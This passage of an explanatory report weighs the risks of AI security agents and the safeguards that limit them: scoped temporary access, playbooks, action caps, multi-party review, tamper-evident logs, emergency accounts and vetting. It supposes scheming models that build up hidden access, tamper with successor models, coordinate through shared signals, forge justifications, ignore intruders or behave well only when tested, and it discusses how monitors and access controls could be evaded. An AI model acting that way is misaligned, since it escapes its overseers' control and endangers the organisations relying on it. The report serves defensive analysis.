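- People are independent of the model in the way that matters most, but can't read everything it does.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, worry about this choice going wrong. A developer might unknowingly use a "scheming" AI system, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, for AI research or even in place of its safety researchers. The system could then build up access and resources undetected. Like Apollo Research's later memorandum, the paper recommends the kind of testing that Apollo does, in this case before a developer uses a model internally. It also calls for emergency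 plans drawn up with governments and a board to oversee internal use.

The SolarWinds attackers reached thousands of organisations by altering one product before it shipped. A misaligned model with enough access to its developer's systems could similarly alter the next model, or the software around it, before customers receive it. The customers' agents would then share a goal because they all came from the same developer. This is the most plausible way for the premise about shared goals to hold, and it depends on one company's access controls.

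Experts seem to think this risk is worth studying but not the most pressing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible work on AI security, drawing on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry and government. Research on how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them came fifth for cost-effectiveness but wasn't among the ten most important areas. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

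Keeping AI out of a developer's defences also carries risk. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue that current security at developers is probably not good enough to stop advanced attackers such as hostile states. If they are right, a developer that does not use its own model for defence may have that model stolen by attackers, who would then run it without safeguards.

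### Do copies have enough in common?

Copies of one model can share a goal but hold different permissions in different organisations. An agent that sorts alerts for a hospital can't wipe laptops at a bank. Suppose 400 of 1,000 organisations use the same model for security. In 300 of them it only reads and recommends, in 80 it acts after a person approves, and in 20 it acts alone. If the model starts to recommend harmful actions, all 400 get bad advice, but only the 20 where it acts alone are harmed immediately. If approvers at half of the 80 let the harmful actions through, the number of organisations harmed rises to 60.

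The objection is strong against a sudden attack by the agents themselves, but weaker if they only have to ignore an attack by someone else. All 400 agents can probably affect what their human colleagues notice. If they all dismissed signs of the same intruder, that person or other AI system could do the damage. Suppliers also set many permissions in advance. Microsoft's attack disruption, for example, is on by default, and customers who accept a supplier's defaults will have systems with the same powers.

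Agents at different companies would also find it difficult to act together, because they normally have no channel for making a plan. OpenAI's agents created a message board during a test, but they could all reach the same software store. Copies could act at the same time without communicating if each responded to the same signal, such as a date or a widely reported event, just as an ordinary software bug can appear everywhere on a certain day. It is therefore easy to see how copies could fail together. Planned action is harder, because each copy would have to judge, without asking, that the others would act too, and any copy that acted early would alert defenders at the other organisations.

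### Would rival models catch it?

A company might use one developer's model to sort security alerts and another developer's model to check the first one's decisions. An unintended goal that arose while training one model won't necessarily appear in the other. The checker doesn't have to be trustworthy in every respect, as long as it has no reason to hide the first model's bad decisions.

Christiano's point about immune systems limits this approach, since a much weaker checker could miss what a stronger model was doing. Rival models may also share weaknesses, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same text. In *AI 2027*, the rival American and Chinese systems strike a deal with each other at the expense of both countries. That is conceivable, but nothing like it has happened so far. A more immediate problem is that many companies don't know which model each of their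 products uses, so they can't be sure that the checker is a rival.

Variety outside the AI systems, such as in operating systems, helps too. CrowdStrike's faulty file didn't affect Mac or Linux machines, so an organisation that ran its most important services on Linux kept them running.

### Can people repair the damage by hand?

The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that organisations can recover when security software fails at many of them at once. Most machines were working again within days, although people had to repair many of them individually. This was a severe test, as GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) describes the outage as potentially one of the largest in history.

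The CrowdStrike outage was in important ways an easy test of recovery, because the company understood the fault within 78 minutes, its own systems kept working, and nothing was resisting the repairs. In the SolarWinds breach, where the attackers were trying to keep their access, recovery took many months, and the defenders couldn't be sure it was complete. A misaligned AI system in charge of accounts could also lock out the people making the repairs.

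Recovery also depends on how many people are available to make repairs. Repairing all 8.5 million machines by hand, at 15 minutes each, would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or five eight-hour days for about 53,000 people. The real effort was smaller, since some machines recovered after several restarts, but organisations evidently had enough people to do the job. If they replaced four-fifths of those people with AI agents and then couldn't use the agents, the remaining people would need 25 days to do the same work.

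The premise that there are too few people therefore looks false today for faults like CrowdStrike's. It could gradually become true without anyone intending it, as companies stop hiring for work that agents do well. The remaining staff may also lose their repair skills if they spend years only approving an agent's repairs.

### Can organisations do without AI defenders?

Attackers have AI too. Gekker and colleagues expect it to help attackers find weaknesses and launch attacks on a larger scale. An analyst who reads alerts one at a time may not keep up with an attacker who runs 1,000 agents. Organisations that refused AI defenders for fear of a rare catastrophe might suffer many ordinary break-ins instead.

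The disagreement depends on how likely and how harmful a shared failure would be, as a rough example shows. Suppose AI defenders cut each organisation's yearly chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 3%. Across 1,000 organisations, that prevents 20 break-ins a year. Suppose they also create a 0.1% yearly chance of a shared failure that hits all 1,000, which averages out to one organisation hit per year. With these figures, the defenders are worth having unless a shared failure does more than 20 times as much harm to each organisation as an ordinary break-in.

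It almost certainly wouldn't for a failure like CrowdStrike's, with recovery in days, but it easily could for a failure from which organisations couldn't recover. People who disagree about AI defenders may therefore agree on how often those systems would fail but disagree on whether anyone could repair the damage.

Organisations can also adopt some uses of AI in defence without others, which the comparison leaves out. Much of the benefit may come from reading many records quickly, while most of the added damage in a shared failure would come from agents that can disable accounts or change permissions on their own. The threat from AI attackers is a good reason to let AI systems help with defence, but organisations should justify each additional power separately.

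## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Companies can limit the damage from AI agents with methods they already use for human administrators. They can grant temporary access for one task, have someone else carry out or approve an action, and restrict how much anyone can do in an hour. They can also store records where the agent can't change them and keep an emergency account. These methods work even if nobody knows whether an agent made a mistake, followed an intruder's planted text or pursued an unintended goal. But some work much better against one of these causes than the others, and most cost money or slow defence against human intruders.

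### Access for one task

Suppose the night agent at Maria's company flags her laptop as suspicious. With standing privilege, the agent could isolate any laptop at any time. With just-in-time access, it must first request a credential from an access service, which checks for an open alert about Maria's laptop and issues a credential that works only on that laptop for 15 minutes. If the agent needs 20 of these credentials a week, it can isolate a laptop during five of the week's 168 hours, 97% less time than with standing privilege.

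A short-lived credential that works only on devices with an alert works well against manipulation from outside, because someone who steals it can't use it the next day. It also stops some errors. If the agent picks the wrong laptop, the service refuses the request unless that laptop also has an alert.

An agent with an unintended goal could wait for a suitable alert or invent a reason for its request. If the agent can open tickets and the service accepts a ticket as a reason, the agent can justify its own requests. The service should therefore check records that the agent can't create or edit, such as alerts that come directly from endpoint protection.

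In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that software which checks permissions only at start-up may keep acting on an outdated approval. They recommend checking every request, with fresh proof of the agent's identity before each privileged one.

The access service has to keep running during an attack, or the agent can't respond. Whoever controls the service also controls everything it can grant, so under tiered administration the service belongs in Tier 0. Staff must decide in advance what counts as a good reason for each action, and a definition that is too narrow will stop the agent during an incident.

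### Recommending without acting

A company can also limit the agent to recommending actions. The agent submits each recommendation in a fixed form, such as "isolate this laptop", and a conventional program with its own credentials carries it out. Engineers often call such a program a playbook, meaning a fixed series of steps that people have written and tested.

Restricting an agent to playbooks limits manipulation because planted text that tells it to export every password has no effect if no playbook exports passwords. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that limits on an agent's privileges belong outside the language model. An agent can still misuse the playbooks it has if it pursues an unintended goal or makes a mistake.

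Separation also doesn't help when the harmful recommendation is to do nothing. An agent that sorts alerts can close one about a real intrusion just by writing a verdict. Staff can recheck a random sample of the closed alerts. If the agent closes 1,000 alerts a day, rechecking 50 at three minutes each takes two and a half hours. But the sample has only a 1 in 20 chance of including any particular mistake, so it is better for measuring how often the agent is wrong than for catching an intruder.

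The main drawback is the work of writing and maintaining the playbooks. When no playbook fits, the agent has to wait for a person, and this is most likely to happen with new kinds of attack.

### A cap on disruptive actions

Suppose a company with 10,000 machines lets its agent isolate at most 20 an hour. A faulty agent could isolate at most 160 machines, or 1.6%, in an unattended eight-hour night. Without the cap, an agent that isolated one machine a second would disconnect all 10,000 in under three hours. The cap limits all three kinds of harm equally, because it doesn't depend on why the agent acts.

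If the 160 machines isolated under the cap include the servers that check passwords, nobody can sign in, so the company also needs a list of machines that the agent can never isolate. The cap should cover all agents together, since ten agents with separate caps could isolate 1,600 machines in a night. Endpoint protection should keep the count, because an agent could get it wrong.

The cap becomes a problem when an intrusion spreads faster than the agent can respond. Suppose ransomware spreads from an undiscovered source to one new machine a minute, and the agent isolates each infected machine immediately. After 20 minutes, the agent has reached the cap for that hour. If nobody intervenes, the ransomware will have infected 480 machines by morning, and 320 of them will still be connected.

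The company can limit this damage by having the system call someone when the agent reaches the cap. If that person answers after 30 minutes and lifts the cap, the ransomware will have infected 50 machines. The agent can then isolate the 30 that are still connected, but they will have had up to half an hour to damage shared files. The company also has to pay someone to be on call, which reduces the savings from using an agent at night.

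An intruder who knows about the cap could trigger 20 false alarms to use it up before the real attack. The call to staff helps here too, as long as whoever answers doesn't assume the alarms are the whole problem.

### Reversible actions and grants of access

A cap helps much less with grants of access. In the earlier example, adding one account to the password-reset group opened a route to 900 systems, so even one wrong grant a night could be too many.

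When an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, its owner can't work and will probably complain within minutes, and staff can then reconnect it. A wrong grant of access is less likely to prompt a complaint, because the person who receives it loses nothing. They might copy files or create a second account, and removing the grant later would undo neither. If the company reviews its groups every three months, a wrong grant will go unreviewed for about 45 days on average.

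This is why companies can automate easily reversed actions sooner than grants of access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as flagging an entry in it.

By the same reasoning, an agent could remove old access before it is trusted to grant new access. If it wrongly removed Maria from a group she still needed, she could ask to rejoin. But removals also need a cap, because an agent that removed every administrator would leave nobody able to reverse the change.

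Gekker and colleagues suggest letting an agent act provisionally while it waits for approval. The system would undo the action if a person refused. This would work well for isolating a laptop, where delay does the most harm, but badly for access to personnel files, because someone could copy them before the refusal.

### Two reviewers

For actions that are hard to undo, a company can use multi-party authorization, where the action runs only after a second party approves it. For example, CISA advises requiring a second administrator's approval for device wipes. The protection is weaker the more often the reviewers make the same mistake.

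Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly approves 5% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both approve the same bad request 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). If their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, and *p* is the rate at which each is wrong, the chance that both are wrong is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both reviewers make a mistake if they are independent, and the second is the extra chance from shared mistakes. With *p* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.6, the result is 0.0025 + 0.0285 = 0.031, or 3.1%.

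| Reviewers | Bad requests approved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One | 50 |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 2.5 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.6 | 31 |
| Two that always make the same mistakes | 50 |

With the correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer misses 62% of the bad requests that the first one missed.

These error rates are invented, but Gekker and colleagues explain why two AI reviewers' errors are likely to be more correlated than two people's. AI systems trained on similar data tend to have the same blind spots, and the same planted text may mislead both. Two people are more likely to know different things. The shift lead might remember that Maria is at a conference, even if the analyst has never heard of her.

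Published advice differs on how far to trust AI reviewers. Gekker and colleagues say that companies shouldn't rely on agents reviewing each other as a primary safeguard. The official joint guidance accepts approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate and adds a human approver when they are high. Whether several agents are enough for moderate stakes depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which a company could estimate by giving them the same bad requests and comparing which ones each approves.

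### When people approve everything

Two human reviewers are safer than two AI reviewers only if they read the requests. Suppose a tired reviewer reads one request in five carefully and approves the rest without looking. If she approves 5% of the bad requests she reads and all of those she doesn't, she approves 81% of bad requests overall. Two such reviewers would both approve about 66% of bad requests even if their mistakes were independent, compared with 3.1% for the two AI reviewers.

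Gekker and colleagues expect reviewer fatigue to be a systemic risk as agents ask for more approvals. NIST gave a similar warning in August in Fisher's post *Back to the Future* (2026). It compared the problem to the fatigue people feel when they get too many sign-in confirmation requests, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* on the Japanese technology site @IT. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, also warned about "consent exhaustion" at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

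If an agent makes 450 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them all takes 15 hours, or about two people's full working day. Checking 20 would take 40 minutes. A company that wants careful approvals has to limit them to a few important actions, such as granting access.

@IT describes one alternative from NIST's post, in which people approve a "flight plan" before the agent starts. The plan sets which actions the agent may take, and the system stops the agent if it goes beyond them. This reduces interruptions, but someone has to predict what the agent will need, which is difficult in an investigation.

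Presenting requests more clearly would also help reviewers. Gekker and colleagues propose giving them a short summary with the details available underneath, and a way to check the summary against the raw data. That check is important if the agent making the request also writes the summary. A company can test how carefully its reviewers work by adding a few deliberately bad requests to the queue and counting how many they approve.

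### Logs that the agent can't change

A company can't undo harm it doesn't know about, so it needs copies of its logs that the agent can search but not change. A different team should manage these copies, using accounts the identity provider doesn't control. The joint guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The store can also make tampering visible. For each record, it calculates a short code, called a hash, from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. Changing an old record changes its hash and all the later ones. An auditor who has kept a copy of last night's final hash can recalculate it and see whether anyone has altered the earlier records.

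Separate logs help staff discover and reverse all three kinds of harm, though they don't prevent it. They are most useful against an agent that makes small changes over several months without reaching an hourly cap. An agent could stop records from reaching the log store, so the store should raise an alarm when a system stops sending them.

Reading the logs probably costs more than storing them. According to the joint guidance, agents' logs can be very large, repetitive and poorly structured, which makes the important entries hard to find. A company could have another AI system read them, but planted text might mislead that system too. The logs also record in detail what 1,000 employees do at work, so they are a privacy risk and an attractive target for intruders.

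### Emergency accounts

If an agent locks out every administrator, the company needs an account that still works. No AI system should be able to disable that account, change its password or alter the rules for signing in to it. On its most important servers, the company can also keep an administrator account that works without the identity provider, in case someone deletes the first account from the provider anyway.

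Emergency accounts help a company recover from all three kinds of harm, but they don't prevent any of them. An agent could also disable an emergency account without any harmful goal. Companies often exempt these accounts from ordinary sign-in rules so that a faulty rule can't block them. An agent that looks for gaps in those rules, as Microsoft's Conditional Access agent does, might propose removing the exemption, and an administrator might accept without realising what the account is for.

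The main drawback of an emergency account is that it carries the most powerful kind of standing privilege. A thief who obtained it could take over the company's systems, so every sign-in should trigger an alert. The company could also divide the password between two people, which protects against a dishonest employee but makes the account unusable if either person can't be reached.

Staff also need to practise using the account, or they may discover during an emergency that the password is out of date. Two half-day drills a year for four people would take up four working days in total, which is a small loss compared with an outage like Stryker's.

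### Eight months at Microsoft

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* reports how several of these safeguards performed in real use. Its authors, who all work for Microsoft, describe a system that controls more than 20 AI agents that help run the networks of hundreds of data centres.

An agent's access can't exceed that of the person it acts for, and further rules restrict which tools, operations and settings it can use. An example rule lets an agent act only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices. Agents can read data from the core platform and network devices but can't change either directly, so they pass that work to playbooks. Temporary access for configuration changes lasts at most eight hours. The riskiest changes need approval from several parties, and an agent can't start that process. In an emergency, a person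 can connect directly to a device, but agents and automated workflows can't.

Over eight months, the authors counted no unauthorised changes. The system detected 47 attempts to gain greater privileges and blocked them all. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two a day at the reported daily rate of 450 agent operations. Decisions took about three milliseconds on average, so the checks themselves caused almost no delay.

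These results are encouraging, but the count of zero unauthorised changes is limited evidence of safety. The agents had no permission to change the core platform or devices, so they would have had to defeat the access controls to make an unauthorised change there. The paper doesn't report a test in which skilled attackers tried to do that. The count also leaves out harmful changes that the rules allowed. For example, if an agent chose the wrong playbook and the playbook restarted a healthy device, the change would still be authorised.

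The authors evaluated their own company's system and had no comparison group. The scale is also somewhat unclear, because the figure is thousands of operations a day in the abstract but 450 for the agents in the results. The larger figure may include the playbooks.

According to the paper, agents regularly try to use tools outside their assigned set because they wrongly believe they have them. This suggests that many refused requests were errors, but the paper doesn't give a cause for each of the 47 attempts. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the system would perform against an agent deliberately looking for a way around it.

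The main drawback for security work is that the person an agent acts for must be signed in. The authors acknowledge that this makes incidents outside working hours harder to handle. At Maria's company, an agent under the same rules might not be able to respond at two in the morning unless an analyst was on shift, which would remove much of the reason for having it.

The system also needs many detailed rules. At first a central team managed them, and a typical change took 5.3 days. When the team responsible for each tool wrote its own rules instead, the time fell to 0.8 days. But every team then needs enough security knowledge to write good rules. According to the paper, the rules also don't fully cover cases in which one agent's output becomes another's input, so the system may miss some of the influence between agents that Parisel tries to measure.

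### Vetting AI systems like staff

The safeguards so far limit what any agent can do. Pistillo and colleagues also want the US government to decide which AI models it can trust with sensitive access, using methods it already applies to staff with security clearances. They argue from a comparison between AI systems and human insiders.

Before giving a model access, an agency would test whether it misuses that access in conditions like those of the job, then monitor it for as long as it was in use. Disqualifying behaviour would be listed in advance. If the model did something on the list, staff would contain it, withdraw its authority and hold a formal review. Pistillo and colleagues think an agency should keep confirming that a model is reliable, since a single check at purchase isn't enough.

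Vetting targets unintended goals more directly than the other safeguards do, but a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Monitoring the model at work can help catch bad behaviour that vetting misses, if staff can see what the model does and tell harmful actions from useful ones.

Vetting would also have to keep up with new versions. If testing takes two weeks and the developer releases a new version every month, the agency will be using an outdated version about half the time. The old version may have security weaknesses that the new one fixes.

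Disqualifying a model could also disrupt an agency's work more than dismissing one analyst would, because it stops every AI agent that runs on that model. Unless the agency has people or a different model ready to take over, the rule will be hard to apply, and managers may keep using a model that has failed the review because they can't do the work without it.

### What official guidance says and what is binding

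The joint guidance is the broadest official advice so far on limiting what agents can do. According to the NSA (2026), which helped to write it, the agencies released it on 30 April 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most intrusion response and nearly all access approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate has since been more positive about agents in cyber defence. In its July statement on the Hugging Face attack, it wrote that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommended starting with well-defined, lower-risk uses and ensuring that people can review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary. But in August it advised individuals not to give agents broad access or decision-making authority (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). These statements are compatible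 if companies start with work such as sorting alerts and give agents more power only after they have performed well.

In the United States, much of the work on standards comes from NIST, including through its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's separate project on agent identity began with the February draft by Booth and colleagues, which drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST published ten principles in a post by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. (Since a September executive order, NIST has used the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, so its newer documents can be hard to find.)

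Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, human involvement when the stakes are higher, and records that an agent can't alter. They also require a company to keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its detailed practice guide.

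NIST, the NSA and CISA have also issued ten practices for handling incidents in which agents evade their operators' controls. The practices are voluntary and apply to companies that train and evaluate advanced models (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). One is to confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving the victims of such agents exposed. Parnes has a commercial interest because he co-founded a security company, but a victim like Hugging Face and the developer whose agents attacked it do need different advice.

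None of this American guidance is binding in itself, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what customers require from suppliers. A voluntary principle could therefore become a condition of a government contract.

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that sets requirements for record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity in AI systems it classes as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, so companies had to work out for themselves how the Act applied. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

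Not every security agent will count as high-risk, because the classification depends on how a company uses the agent and whom it affects. For example, Nannini and colleagues put agents that rank job applicants in the high-risk class, but not ordinary coding agents. European data protection law applies to any agent that processes personal data, high-risk or not, so it would cover an agent that reads Maria's sign-in records. The law limits how the company handles her information, but the company would still have to set its own cap on how many laptops the agent can isolate in an hour.
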